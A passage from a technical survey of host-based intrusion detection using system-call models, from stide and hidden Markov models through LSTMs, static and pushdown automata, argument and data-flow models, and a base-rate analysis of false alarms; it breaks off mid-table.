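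"Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls: Alternative Data Models" tested stide, RIPPER, HMMs and a variant of stide called t-stide. Stide counts a sequence as a mismatch if it never appears in the normal training data, and t-stide also counts sequences that make up less than 0.001% of that data. T-stide was therefore a direct test of the idea that rare behaviour is suspicious.

The group chose a threshold for each method that gave an average detection rate above 95%. Stide, t-stide and the HMMs each detected 96.9% of the attacks on average, missing two of the login traces. RIPPER detected 95.3% and missed three. The missed traces were very hard to detect, since some of the Trojan recordings came from ordinary users who never used the back door.

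The methods differed more in their false alarms. HMMs had the best accuracy on average, but no method was best for every program, and t-stide was consistently worse than the others. Its weakness is that a few sequences can dominate a program's traces, which makes other normal sequences look rare by comparison. Most of xlock's long recording, for example, consists of the same five calls repeated. A conditional probability partly avoids this problem, because even if a program seldom enters a routine, the calls that follow may be entirely predictable once it does.

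Results differed more between programs than between methods. False-positive rates ranged over several orders of magnitude, and for every method they were among the highest on sendmail, a large and complicated program, and on the New Mexico recordings of lpr. The New Mexico lpr data cover fifteen months, compared with two weeks for the MIT data, and Warrender's group guessed that the longer recordings include more changes in the network and in people's habits.

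They concluded that the choice of what to record matters more than the choice of model. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because all four methods used the same kind of data, the order of system calls. It does show that the extra power of an HMM made little difference on these data, and that a result for one program does not reliably predict the result for another.

Even the small advantage of HMMs is uncertain. Warrender's group counted false alarms per decision, which favours the HMM because one misplaced call can cause several mismatches in overlapping windows but only one in an HMM. They gave no error estimates and cautioned that one more data set might have changed the ranking. Forrest and colleagues say in their retrospective that such comparisons were easy to skew through the choice of data sets.

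### A language model for system calls

*LSTM-Based System-Call Language Modeling and Robust Ensemble Method* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2016) treats a trace as a text in which each system call is a word. A language model estimates the probability of the next word from the earlier ones, and this probability is the factor used in the anomaly score. The paper's model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), then a leading type of network for language.

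The network processes one call at a time. It converts each call into a vector, a list of numbers learned during training, and uses it to update an internal state that carries information about all the calls so far. The output layer uses this state to compute a probability for every possible next call, so the network doesn't need a fixed window or a table of contexts. In simpler recurrent networks, the training signal tends to vanish or grow out of control over long sequences. An LSTM's memory cell reduces this problem, so a call can affect predictions much later in the trace.

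Kim's group trained the network on normal traces only, adjusting its parameters to make those traces as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the traces' anomaly scores.

The learned vectors give some idea of how the model generalises. Calls with similar functions ended up close together, for example `select`, `pselect6` and `ppoll`, which all wait until a file or connection is ready. A method that compares calls against a list of sequences treats these three as no more alike than any other calls.

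Because each network learns slightly different patterns, the group combined three: one layer of 200 units, one layer of 400, and two layers of 400. If *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the score of trace *x* from network *i*, and *b*<sub>i</sub> is that network's median score on the normal training data, the combined score of *m* networks is

(1/*m*) ∑ σ(*f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) − *b*<sub>i</sub>), where σ(*z*) = *z* if *z* is positive and 0.001*z* otherwise.

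Suppose the three scores lie 0.5 above, 0.3 below and 0.2 below their medians. Their plain average is zero, because the two low scores cancel the high one. The combined score is about 0.17, because the low scores barely reduce it. A trace gets a low combined score only if all three networks score it as ordinary.

The main test used ADFA-LD, a public collection of traces from around 2012. The group trained on 833 normal traces and tested on 4,372 other normal traces and 746 attack traces. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.928, compared with 0.890 for plain averaging and 0.859 for voting. At a threshold that caught 90% of the attacks, 16% of the normal traces raised an alarm. False alarms (about 700) therefore outnumbered real ones (about 670), even though attacks made up 15% of the test traces, a far larger share than on a working computer.

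Kim and colleagues also cite earlier results on ADFA-LD at the same detection rate. Stide raised false alarms on 23% of normal traces and an HMM on 42%. A simpler neural network with hand-designed features raised them on 13%, slightly fewer than the LSTMs. The HMM did far worse than stide on this dataset, whereas on the data used in 1999 it had been slightly better on average.

The group also tested whether a model trained on one machine works on another. They trained a network on normal sessions from a Solaris server in KDD98, a 1998 collection. On other sessions from that collection, it detected all 41 attacks with 2.3% false alarms. The same network then detected 99.8% of the attack traces for lpr in the New Mexico data, with 5.5% false alarms. This is encouraging for operators who don't want to collect a new profile at every site, but all 2,002 of those attack traces come from a single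 type of attack, so the result is evidence of transfer for only that type.

### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

LSTMs are now mostly a baseline for newer detectors. *LIGHT-HIDS* (Gungor, Kale and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector light enough to run on small devices at the edge of a network. It trains a small convolutional network, which combines neighbouring calls into progressively shorter summaries, to place normal sequences close together in a space of features. A second lightweight program then scores how isolated a new sequence is, and the detector flags the sequence if its score is more than two standard deviations above the mean for normal validation data. If those scores follow a bell curve, as the method assumes, about 2% of harmless sequences will be flagged.

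They report results as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and low if either quantity is low. The monitor in the earlier example, with a recall of 90% and a precision of 27%, has an F1 of about 0.41. The test covered two attacks from the Leipzig Intrusion Detection Data Set (LID-DS): brute-force password guessing and SQL injection, in which the attacker hides database commands in ordinary input.

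| Detector | Password guessing | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| LIGHT-HIDS | 0.973 | 0.766 |
| Best next-call model | 0.958 (LSTM) | 0.735 (convolutional and recurrent hybrid) |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.955 | 0.732 |
| Best general time-series detector | 0.775 | 0.702 |

Changing the attack lowered the scores of the top three detectors by about 0.2 each, while the differences between them were at most 0.034. The 1999 results followed the same pattern, although the results for the time-series detectors show that a poor choice of method can also lower scores substantially. LIGHT-HIDS has a clearer advantage in speed, running up to 75 times faster than the baselines.

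This test may understate how well the next-call models can perform. Gungor and colleagues scored each step by the probability of the model's most likely next call, rather than the probability of the call the program actually made, so an unexpected call can affect the score only by making the model less certain about later calls.

Other recent systems use transformers, the type of network behind current large language models. A transformer relates each item in a sequence directly to the others, without carrying everything forward in one internal state. Researchers can train one on system calls in place of an LSTM, but some use models already trained on ordinary text. *Semantic-Aware Advanced Persistent Threat Detection Using Autoencoders on LLM-Encoded System Logs* (2026) describes a detector for long, stealthy intrusions that converts system logs into vectors with a language model called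 MPNet. A second network, an autoencoder, learns to compress and reconstruct the vectors, and a large reconstruction error indicates an anomaly.

A large language model can also judge the logs directly. *HIDBench* (Sun and Tian, 2026) is a benchmark for this, built by converting three public collections of system logs (DARPA-E3, DARPA-E5 and NodLink) into input that such models can process. Some models raised alerts conservatively and had low false-positive rates, while others produced far too many alerts. Performance depended strongly on how complex the data were. A general model encodes some information about what commands and files are for, which a next-call model lacks, but it doesn't start with a profile of normal behaviour on the machine being monitored.

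Some sequence models do not use a profile of normal behaviour. *CryptoGuard* (2025) targets malware that secretly uses a victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. One stage is trained on labelled examples of known malware families and estimates the probability of each family from a process's most recent calls. This helps an operator choose the right clean-up, but the model has no label for a family that was missing from its training data.

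Tao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Resource-Aware Behavior Reconstruction and Hierarchical Semantic Learning Framework for Host Intrusion Detection*, question whether the raw order of calls is worth modelling. Modern programs often run many processes and threads (parallel strands of work within a process) at once, so neighbouring calls in a trace that lists them all by time may be unrelated. Tao's group trained standard classifiers on labelled harmless and malicious traces, using counts of short call sequences. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached an F1 of 0.92 with counts of single calls but only 0.73 with sequences of seven. The same change lowered F1 from 0.91 to 0.21 for a classifier that compares each trace with its nearest neighbours.

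The researchers then grouped the calls by the file or other resource they acted on. This helped considerably with the longer sequences, but the best XGBoost result was still 0.92, no better than counting single calls in the raw traces. Their complete detector, which also models the relationships between processes, averaged 0.986. The New Mexico group avoided the worst of this mixing by keeping a separate trace for each process, so the result isn't direct evidence against their short windows. But it does mean that remembering more earlier calls helps little if the calls come from unrelated activities. King and colleagues have also tested deep-learning sequence models on raw kernel recordings of AI agents, which a later section covers.

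### Public datasets and their limits

Most of these results come from a few public collections:

| Dataset | How its makers recorded it | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico (UNM) | Individual Unix programs in the 1990s, partly in everyday use and partly with scripts | Mostly one type per program, from public advisories |
| KDD98 | Audit records of sessions on a Solaris 2.5.1 server | 41 sessions of 10 types |
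| ADFA-LD | One machine running Ubuntu 11.04, around 2012 | 746 traces of 6 types |
| LID-DS | System calls of normal activity and attacks, in subsets for different kinds of attack | Include password guessing and SQL injection |
| Tao and colleagues | Everyday Linux use in 15 application scenarios, recorded with the tool Sysdig | 329 samples of exploits and malware |

The number of attack traces can be misleading. In the lpr data, each attack consists of 1,001 print jobs. Warrender's group counted an attack as detected if any one of those jobs raised an alarm, while Kim's group counted every job as a separate attack. Neither count is strong evidence about the next attack on lpr, which may work completely differently.

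A detector can also score well by learning something incidental about the recordings. Some of the Trojan traces in the New Mexico collection came from a real break-in, and they were easy to detect because the intruder's program was a different version from the one it replaced. A harmless software update might have caused the same alarm. Normal data recorded from scripts leave out much of what real users do, and Kim and colleagues warn that recording under fixed conditions can bias what a model learns as normal behaviour. A monitor trained on such data may look accurate on more data from the same scripts but raise frequent false alarms in an office.

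Old recordings are also a problem because a program's calls can change with a new version of Linux, as they did for cp, and attackers' techniques have changed since 2012. New collections help, but only for a time, and they still contain far too many attacks. About one in five of the samples from Tao's group is malicious, and precision and F1 both fall when attacks are rarer, as a later section explains.

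Many widely used collections, including ADFA-LD, contain only the names of the calls. Researchers can use them to compare models of call order, but not to test detectors that also use the arguments. Tao and colleagues kept the arguments in their recordings partly for this reason.

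## Models that use the program's code, call arguments and data flow

A model of call order treats every `read` as the same event, regardless of which part of the program makes the call or which file it reads. Richer models add one or both of these details. *Gray-Box Extraction of Execution Graphs for Anomaly Detection* (Gao, Reiter and Song, 2004) sorts detectors by the information they use to build their models. A black-box detector, such as stide, uses only what a process passes to the kernel. A gray-box detector also reads the memory of the running process. A white-box detector builds its model from the program's source code or compiled file, so it needs no sample runs.

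### Program locations as states

An automaton is a set of states with permitted moves between them. The hidden Markov models of 1999 were automata with probabilities attached, and they were slow to train because the software had to infer the states from the order of the calls. In *A fast automaton-based method for detecting anomalous program behaviors* (2001), Sekar, Bendre and colleagues took the states from the running process instead. At each system call, their monitor reads the program counter, which holds the address of the instruction that the process is executing. Each address from which the program makes a system call becomes a state, and the monitor adds a move between two states when one directly follows the other in a training run.

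Suppose a copying program opens a file at address 10, reads at 20, writes at 30 and closes the file at 40. If the training run copies two blocks of data, the automaton has the moves 10→20, 20→30, 30→20 and 30→40. It also accepts longer copies, because a process can repeat the loop between 20 and 30 any number of times. Stide with a window of six, trained on the same run, would report mismatches for a copy of three blocks.

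The automaton is stricter than stide about where calls come from. If an attacker's injected code calls `write`, the call comes from an unknown address, so the monitor raises an alarm even if a `write` would have been normal at that point in the sequence.

Forrest and colleagues report that such an automaton reaches a stable profile about ten times faster than a list of fixed-length sequences. Checking a call also takes little computation, since it needs only a table lookup. *Anomaly Detection Using Call Stack Information* (Feng, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2003) cites an estimate by Sekar's group that the automaton added about 3% to a program's running time, while intercepting the system calls added 100% to 250%.

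Shared libraries, which are files of common code that many programs load when they run, cause difficulty because they may load at a different address each time. Sekar's group dealt with this by tracing each library call back to the place in the main program that led to it. In tests by Feng and colleagues on a web server, however, less than 1% of the system calls came directly from the main program. The automaton therefore merged most of the server's behaviour into a few coarse states and might miss an attack inside a library, such as a Trojan version of the library file.

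### Impossible paths and the call stack

Programs consist of functions, which are pieces of code that other parts of the program can run. When one function starts another, the process saves a return address, the place where it will continue when the new function finishes. The saved addresses form the call stack.

An automaton of program locations ignores the stack, and an attacker can exploit this. Suppose a server treats guests and administrators differently, but both branches of its code use the same function, `note`, to write a line to a log. The normal traces are:

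- for a guest, `open, write, close`
- for an administrator, `setuid, write, execve`

`setuid` changes the user account a process runs as, and `execve` runs another program. In both traces, the `write` comes from the same address inside `note`, so the automaton has only one state for it. From that state, the automaton allows either `close` or `execve` next.

An attacker now connects as a guest and overwrites the return address of `note`, so the process continues in the administrator's branch. The trace is `open, write, execve`, and the automaton accepts it because each move occurs in some normal run. The unaltered program could never produce this trace, because a function always returns to the place that called it. Researchers call this an impossible path.

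Stide would catch this example with a window of three. But if `note` made five or more system calls, no window of six could contain both the `open` and the `execve`, so stide would miss the attack too.

Feng's group developed a model called VtPath to close this gap. At each system call, the monitor lists all the return addresses on the stack, followed by the current program location. Let the list for the previous call be *b*<sub>0</sub>, …, *b*<sub>m</sub> and the list for the current call *a*<sub>0</sub>, …, *a*<sub>n</sub>, and let *l* be the first position where they differ. The route between the two calls, or virtual path, is

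*b*<sub>m</sub> → Exit; …; *b*<sub>l+1</sub> → Exit; *b*<sub>l</sub> → *a*<sub>l</sub>; Entry → *a*<sub>l+1</sub>; …; Entry → *a*<sub>n</sub>.

The process leaves some functions, moves forward within a function that both lists share, and enters some new ones. In the server example, the attack produces a path that leaves `note`, starts from the guest's return address and arrives at the administrator's `execve`. No training run contains this path, so VtPath raises an alarm. It also raises one for an unknown return address, the wrong system call at a known location, or a stack too damaged for the monitor to read.

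The group wrote two small vulnerable programs to test this. One resembles the example above, with a function that reads a command from either a regular user or an administrator. The other uses one function to check a user name and then a password. At the password prompt, the attacker enters a valid user name followed by zeros, which overflow into the variable that selects the check. The program then checks the user name again instead of the password and grants access. Both checks make the same system calls in the same order. VtPath detected both attacks, which fixed-length sequences and Sekar's automaton missed.

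VtPath also misses some attacks, because it examines the stack only during system calls. Suppose a function reads some input, checks the user's permission without making any system calls, and then starts a shell. If an attacker makes the process skip the check, VtPath can't detect it, because the calls, their locations and the return addresses are all the same as when an administrator passes the check.

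On a file-transfer server, this model did about as well as the group's own version of Sekar's automaton, though such a specific model might be expected to raise more false alarms. Neither raised any false alarms after training on more than a million system calls. However, scripts imitating users generated both the training and the test traffic, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do on a server with real users.

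### Filling in the gaps between recorded runs

Models trained on sample runs can flag harmless behaviour simply because two familiar events occur in a new combination. Take a function that makes an `fstat` call and then, depending on its input, either a `read` or a `write`. The main program runs this function, makes a `getpid` call to look up its own process number, and runs the function again. In training, the function happens to read the first time and write the second:

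`fstat, read, getpid, fstat, write`

If a later run writes first and reads second, VtPath raises a false alarm, because no training run went from that `write` to `getpid`.

The execution graph of Gao and colleagues, adapted here from one of their examples, avoids this mistake. It has separate connections for entering a function, moving forward inside it and returning from it. Training shows that both places in the main program run the same function, and that this function can end after either call. The software therefore adds the missing connections that let either ending lead back to either place. It still rejects impossible paths because each return must match the place that started the function.

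Gao's group proved two theorems about how far this generalisation goes. They compare the execution graph with the program's control-flow graph, a map of every route that the code allows. If the training runs contain no attack that tampers with return addresses, then

*L*(execution graph) ⊆ *L*(control-flow graph),

where *L* is the set of traces that a model accepts, including the return addresses. The execution graph therefore never accepts a route that the code rules out.

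The other theorem is that, for any set of training runs, some program could have produced them and has a control-flow graph that accepts exactly the same traces as the execution graph. The runs alone can't rule out that the monitored program is this one, so any method that learns only from them risks missing an intrusion if it accepts a trace that the execution graph rejects.

The theorems give no estimate of how many false alarms or missed attacks to expect in practice, and the group's experiments measured only speed. Checking a call took between 0.13 and 1.06 microseconds on four server programs. Collecting the return addresses added less than 6% to the time needed to compile a Linux kernel.

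### Models derived from the code

In *Intrusion Detection via Static Analysis* (2001), Wagner and Dean built a model from a program's source code, without training. Their software used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to work out which orders of system calls the program allows, and built an automaton that accepts all of them. The analysis generally can't predict which branch a program will take, so it includes every branch. The model therefore accepts any trace that the unaltered program can produce, and an alarm means that the process has done something its code doesn't allow.

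A correct model of this kind raises no false alarms, but is difficult to build. Many programs use function pointers, which let them choose at run time which function to call next. Giffin, Jha and Miller (2004), in *Efficient Context-Sensitive Intrusion Detection*, identified the possible targets for 70% to 80% of these choices in six Solaris programs. For the rest, their model allows every function that a pointer could refer to. This prevents false alarms, but the model also accepts traces that the program can't produce.

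Signals are another complication because they can interrupt a program at almost any point and start a separate piece of code. A program that changes its own instructions while running can also depart from the model without any attack. The source code is often unavailable, and Gao and colleagues point out that compiled programs for x86 processors, the usual kind in personal computers, are hard to analyse because their instructions vary in length and some jumps have targets that depend on the data. In 2004 they knew of no white-box intrusion detector for that platform. Ben-Cohen and Wool (2008) later presented one for Linux, *Korset*, again promising zero false alarms.

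Giffin's group also excluded interpreted languages. A model built from a Python interpreter's code must allow whatever any Python script might do, so it rules out very little. Unix shells raise the same problem, and AI agents often act through them.

The design thus rules out false alarms, provided that the analysis covers everything, but nobody measured the false alarm rate on busy machines. Giffin's tests, for example, measured running time, memory use and precision.

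### The price of remembering the stack

An automaton derived from code can contain impossible paths, as can one learned from runs. In the server example, it would accept `open, write, execve` because it lets `note` return to either branch. Wagner and Dean addressed this with a pushdown automaton, which has a stack. When the process enters `note` from the guest's branch, the automaton stores the return location in that branch on its stack, and must return there when the function ends. The only call it then permits after `open, write` is `close`, so it rejects the attack.

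This precision required a lot of computation. The monitor received only the system calls, so it had to work out which functions the process might have entered on the way to each one. It followed every possible route, keeping a separate stack for each. Functions that call themselves could make the number of possible stacks unlimited. A known algorithm handles such cases, but its worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number of states. According to Feng and colleagues, monitoring added more than 40 minutes per transaction for half of the programs that Wagner and Dean tested. Wagner and Dean ended up suggesting a less precise model.

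Giffin's group removed most of the guesswork by rewriting the monitored program. Their software inserts a dummy system call before and after each relevant function call, and each pair has its own label. If the process enters `note` with the label B, it must leave with the label B, and the monitor follows only the route that the labels indicate. The group named this the Dyck model, after the mathematical languages of matched brackets, because the labels pair up in the same way.

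The dummy calls brought a new cost, because a loop can run the same function millions of times. The group therefore had the program hold back each label until a real system call occurred. If a function finished without making one, the program discarded its labels. They call this squelching, and its effect on running times, in seconds, was large:

| Task | No monitor | Simple automaton | Dyck, all labels | Dyck, squelched |
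|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip compresses 13 MB of text | 7.02 | 6.61 | 610.64 | 7.16 |
| cat joins 38 files, 500 MB in total | 54.65 | 56.32 | 895.67 | 80.78 |
| procmail filters a 1 MB message | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| eject opens the CD drive | 5.14 | 5.17 | 5.19 | 5.22 |

The small differences are measurement noise. Programs that spend most of their time on system calls still have noticeable overhead. The squelched model's overhead was 48% for cat.

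An attacker who controls the process can forge labels, but these must still match a path in the model, which the monitor keeps in a separate process. *Formalizing Sensitivity in Static Analysis for Intrusion Detection* (2004) presents another pushdown model, VPStatic, which avoids ambiguity about the stack.

Giffin and colleagues measured precision by the average branching factor, which is the number of potentially dangerous system calls that the monitor would accept next, averaged over all steps. A low value means that an attacker can make few dangerous calls without being detected. For procmail, the factor fell from 14.2 with the simple automaton to 0.79 with the squelched Dyck model.

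Part of this improvement may come from how it was measured. The labels count as steps too, and the squelched programs made two to five times as many calls as with the simple automaton. The extra steps lower the average even if the attacker's openings stay the same. This could account for a factor of up to about five, which still leaves a considerable gain. The group didn't report how many real attacks either model would catch.

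A pushdown automaton that uses only system calls can't reject every impossible path. It rejects the attack on the example server because the `open` call shows that the process is in the guest's branch. Without the `open` and `setuid` calls, the guest's normal trace would be `write, close` and the administrator's would be `write, execve`, so a guest who jumped to the administrator's branch would produce a normal administrator's trace. Feng's two test attacks work this way. Feng's group didn't have the software for Wagner and Dean's pushdown model, so they worked through its algorithm by hand and concluded that it would miss both attacks. VtPath has an advantage against such attacks because it reads the real stack.

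### Paths that are permitted but harmful

A model that accepts everything the code allows will accept the use of features that nobody on a particular machine uses. Forrest and colleagues argue that this is a serious limitation, because attacks often use those features. Their example is a program whose administrator has forgotten to disable debugging access. An intruder who uses that access makes the program do only what its programmers wrote, so a model based on the code raises no alarm. A profile learned from normal runs may well raise one, because debugging isn't part of the program's usual behaviour.

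The decode attack on sendmail probably belongs in the same category, because the attacker only sent mail to an old alias that sendmail's own code handled. The lists of normal sequences gave a weak signal for this attack, but a correct static model would presumably not detect it at all.

In the terms that Hofmeyr's group used, static analysis finds illegal behaviour, while training finds abnormal behaviour. A model built by static analysis raises no alarm for anything legal, so it would be of little use to an operator who wants to know about full disks and misconfigured accounts as well as intrusions.

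Including the program's configuration, such as its command-line options, can narrow a static model by leaving out disabled features. Refining the model with recorded runs can also narrow it, but this can bring back some false alarms because the recordings may not include rare but harmless features.

### What the calls act on

All the models above can miss an attack that changes only the arguments. Suppose a web server with root authority has a flaw in the way it turns page addresses into file names. Here are two requests to it:

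| Call | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| `openat` | `/var/www/index.html`, read-only | `/etc/shadow`, read-only |
| `read` | from that file | from that file |
| `write` | to the visitor's connection | to the visitor's connection |
| `close` | that file | that file |

The file `/etc/shadow` contains the users' passwords in scrambled form. The two requests differ only in the file name. Their calls have the same names and order. The calls come from the same places in the code, with the same return addresses, because the attacker hasn't injected anything or changed the program's path through the code.

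Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues (2003), in *On the Detection of Anomalous System Call Arguments*, took the opposite approach to stide, ignoring the order of the calls and modelling only their arguments. According to Forrest and colleagues, the group used several models. One learns the usual lengths of a string argument, another its usual mix of characters, and a third, a Markov model, its usual structure. If an argument takes only a few different values, the monitor can list them.

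To see what a length model can do, suppose the file names in training average 20 characters, with a standard deviation of 5. Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper limit on the probability of a length at least as far from the average as some length *l*:

*p* ≤ σ<sup>2</sup>/(*l* − μ)<sup>2</sup>,

where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. For a name of 220 characters the limit is 25/40,000, or about 0.06%. Such a name is very suspicious, and an attacker may well need one that long to overflow a buffer. For `/etc/shadow`, which has 11 characters, the limit is about 31%, so its length is unremarkable. The structure model might still catch it if all the normal names begin with `/var/www/`.

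Forrest and colleagues report that the successful tests of this approach were mainly on buffer overflows. Those attacks tend to have long, strange arguments, so the tests are weaker evidence that the approach would detect an attack that puts a short, ordinary-looking file name in the wrong place.

*Anomalous System Call Detection* (Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, 2006) extended the method by combining the models' outputs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that can represent how the outputs depend on each other. A simple sum would treat a string's length and character mix as independent evidence, although a strange string is often unusual in both.

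Argument profiles must also work better for some programs than for others. A web server usually reads from a few directories, so a read from an unfamiliar one is suspicious. A text editor or cp opens whatever file the user names. For such programs, a strict list of normal file names would produce constant false alarms, and a loose one would accept nearly everything.

### Relations between arguments

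A value can also be normal in one session and harmful in another. Suppose Ana and Ben both use a login program that checks the user's password and then calls `setuid` to switch to their account. During training, it switches to account 1001 for Ana and 1002 for Ben. A monitor that only checks arguments against a list of normal values accepts both numbers in any session, so it misses the case where Ben logs in and the program switches to Ana's account. To catch this, the monitor must compare the `setuid` argument with the account the program looked up earlier in the same session.

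A model of data flow represents relations between the arguments and results of different calls, typically that two values are equal or that a file lies inside a directory named earlier. For the web server, the relation might be that every file it sends lies inside the directory given in its configuration. This rule rejects `/etc/shadow`, and it still works on a machine that keeps the pages in a different directory, whereas a list of file names would not.

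Bhatkar, Chaturvedi and Sekar (2006), in *Dataflow anomaly detection*, developed a way to learn a program's data-flow behaviour from its traces. They argued that models that use only the order of calls are vulnerable to attacks including mimicry, race conditions and attacks on security-critical data. *Improving Attack Detection in Host-Based IDS by Learning Properties of System Call Arguments*, which describes the same approach, formally defines data-flow behaviour on traces and presents an algorithm that works on top of other models. Forrest and colleagues report that combining data flow with the order of calls improved detection further.

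The simplest way to learn relations is to start with every candidate and delete each one that a normal run violates. This can take many comparisons, since 200 arguments form 19,900 pairs. Knowing where in the program each call is made helps the monitor distinguish two `open` calls that serve different purposes. The monitor may still learn relations that held during training only by coincidence. If Ana is the only person who uses a program during training, and all her files are in her home directory, the monitor may learn that the program never opens files anywhere else. It would then raise a false alarm when another user, Ben, first opens his own files.

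A model that checks relations between file names can also miss attacks. In the rdist attack, the attacker replaces a temporary file that rdist has created with a link of the same name. When rdist then sets the permissions, it uses the same name as when it created the file, as it would in a normal run. To detect the switch, the monitor would need to record which file each name led to.

Static analysis can find some relations without any training. Giffin and colleagues analyzed a small example program and found that the first argument of a `read` call must be the number returned by the previous `open`, and that the length must be 16 or 128 bytes. Across their six test programs, this analysis recovered 32% to 69% more arguments than an earlier method, which looked only for constant values inside a single function.

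The same group also used the values that system calls return. If the program's code skips a `read` when an `open` fails, the model can reject a `read` that follows a failed `open`. This helps against an attacker who pads a harmful sequence with calls meant to fail. Return values affected which path the program took at 45 of the 108 places where cat makes system calls, and at 101 of 159 in eject.

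The overhead of using arguments varies widely. Forrest and colleagues report that the argument models of Kruegel's group had low overhead. Tandon and Chan's system, which learned rules for both call sequences and arguments, ran 4 to 10 times slower with arguments than without them.

### Links across the whole machine

The models so far each cover a single program. Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues distinguish such program-level detectors from those that monitor the whole operating system and may combine the behaviour of all its processes. A provenance graph is one way to organise the record of a whole system's activity. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its links are events such as reads, writes and process starts, usually marked with their times.

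Suppose an intruder uses two ordinary programs to steal a private key. The archiving program tar reads the key and writes it into an archive, and a few minutes later an upload program reads the archive and sends it to an outside server. Packing files is normal for tar, and sending files is normal for the upload program. In a provenance graph, the two traces join at the archive:

private key → tar → archive → upload program → outside server

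An analyst who notices the connection to the server can follow the links back to the key. A monitor can also search for such routes automatically. Data-flow relations like those Bhatkar's group learned wouldn't normally reveal such a route, because they link calls within one program's trace.

However, the links show only that information could have flowed. If a browser reads 200 files and later writes 50, the graph contains 10,000 possible routes from a file it read to one it wrote, but information may never have flowed along most of them. The problem is worse for long-running programs, because they gradually connect almost everything on the machine.

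The 2026 detector by Tao and colleagues uses some of the same links between processes and files, and it did better than counts of single calls. But it has several other components, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from these links.

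## False alarms, rare attacks and changing behaviour

Any profile learned from normal runs will sometimes flag harmless behaviour. Models derived correctly from a program's code avoid this, but they accept anything the code allows. In the opening example, one trace in 50 came from an attack, and a false-positive rate of 5% made nearly three in four alarms false. Attacks make up a far smaller share of the activity on most working computers, so an even larger share of most detectors' alarms would be false there.

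### Bayes' rule and rare attacks

Let π be the share of sessions that are attacks, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. A random session is an attack that raises an alarm with probability π*r*, and a harmless session that raises one with probability (1 − π)*f*. The precision is therefore

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Axelsson (2000) used Bayes' rule in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* to argue that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do.

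Suppose a company records 100,000 sessions, 10 of which are attacks, and its monitor has a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 2.5%. On average the monitor catches 9.8 of the attacks. It also flags 2.5% of the 99,990 harmless sessions, which is about 2,500. Precision is therefore 9.8/2,510, or about 0.4%. An analyst who needs five minutes per alarm would spend more than 200 hours checking them all.

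Better recall hardly helps, since a monitor that caught all ten attacks would still have a precision of 0.4%. Lowering the false-positive rate has a much larger effect:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2,500 | 9.8 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 9.8 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9.8 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 9.8 | 91% |

An alarm has even odds of being real when there are as many false alarms as real ones. This requires a false-positive rate of *f* = 9.8/99,990, or about 1 in 10,000. The monitor's rate is about 250 times that.

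The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are. It also makes the absence of an alarm seem more informative than it is. In the example, a session without an alarm is almost certainly harmless, but attacks are so rare that the same is true of a session on an unmonitored machine.

Axelsson's scenario was a small site with a couple of dozen users and about a million audit records a day. He grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each and assumed that two of these events belonged to attacks. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector would raise one false alarm and two real ones a day. At 1 in 1,000, only 2% of the alarms would be real. The attack frequency was a guess, and a site with one attack a month would need a false-positive rate about 60 times lower for the same precision.

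The precision people need is less clear. Axelsson knew of no experiments with security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. He concluded that most people would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. The number of alarms must matter too, since few people would mind checking two false alarms a week.

### What counts as one case

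The false-positive rate above is a share of sessions. Researchers also report shares of system calls, windows, processes or files, and these figures can differ enormously for the same detector. If each harmless window raises an alarm independently with probability *q*, a session of *n* windows raises at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For sessions of 1,000 windows, a rate of 2.5% per session corresponds to only 0.0025% per window.

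Warrender and colleagues measured false alarms as a share of individual windows or calls, but counted an attack as detected if the signal crossed the threshold at any point. Both choices are sensible. A server may run for months as a single trace, and counting that trace as one false alarm would hide all the others. Most windows in an attack look normal, so it makes sense to count detection over the whole attack. But because the two rates use different units, putting them into Bayes' rule would give a meaningless value for precision.

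Warrender's group estimated that falsely flagging one call in 1,000 is roughly equivalent to flagging every trace, because traces are often about 1,000 calls long. If false alarms are independent, 63% of 1,000-call traces would be flagged, and fewer would be if the false alarms cluster. Either way, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per call would be useless in practice.

Axelsson's review of published detectors has this problem. He judged that two of the methods in Warrender's comparison, RIPPER and the hidden Markov model, came close to the false alarm rate he required, 1 in 100,000. But his requirement was per event of ten audit records, while their results were per window or call. He acknowledged that he had avoided the question of units.

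Alarms per day are easier to interpret. Inoue and Somayaji preferred them because people handle the alarms, and because some programs make many more calls than others. In their data, the name server `named` made about 250,000 calls a day and the screen-locking program xlock about 8 million. One false alarm per million calls means one every four days on `named` but eight a day on xlock. Lookahead pairs with a window of six had about that rate on `named`, so an organisation with 1,000 such servers would get about 260 false alarms a day.

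For provenance graphs, alarms are often counted by node. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) examined 994 alarms that the detector ThreaTrace had raised on CADETS, a recording of staged attacks made for the US defence research agency DARPA. Only seven were on nodes labelled as part of an attack in ThreaTrace's own list, a precision of 0.7%. ThreaTrace's usual scoring also counts labelled nodes within two links of an alarm as detected, and ignores false alarms within two links of a labelled node. With this scoring, the same alarms have a precision of 94%.

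An alarm near a malicious file might lead an analyst to it, but being near an attack is weak evidence that an alarm is useful. Moon and colleagues examined another detector's false alarms and found that comparable harmless nodes were often close to an attack too.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives daily figures for several general-purpose detectors on CADETS data containing three attacks:

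| Method | Attacks found | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
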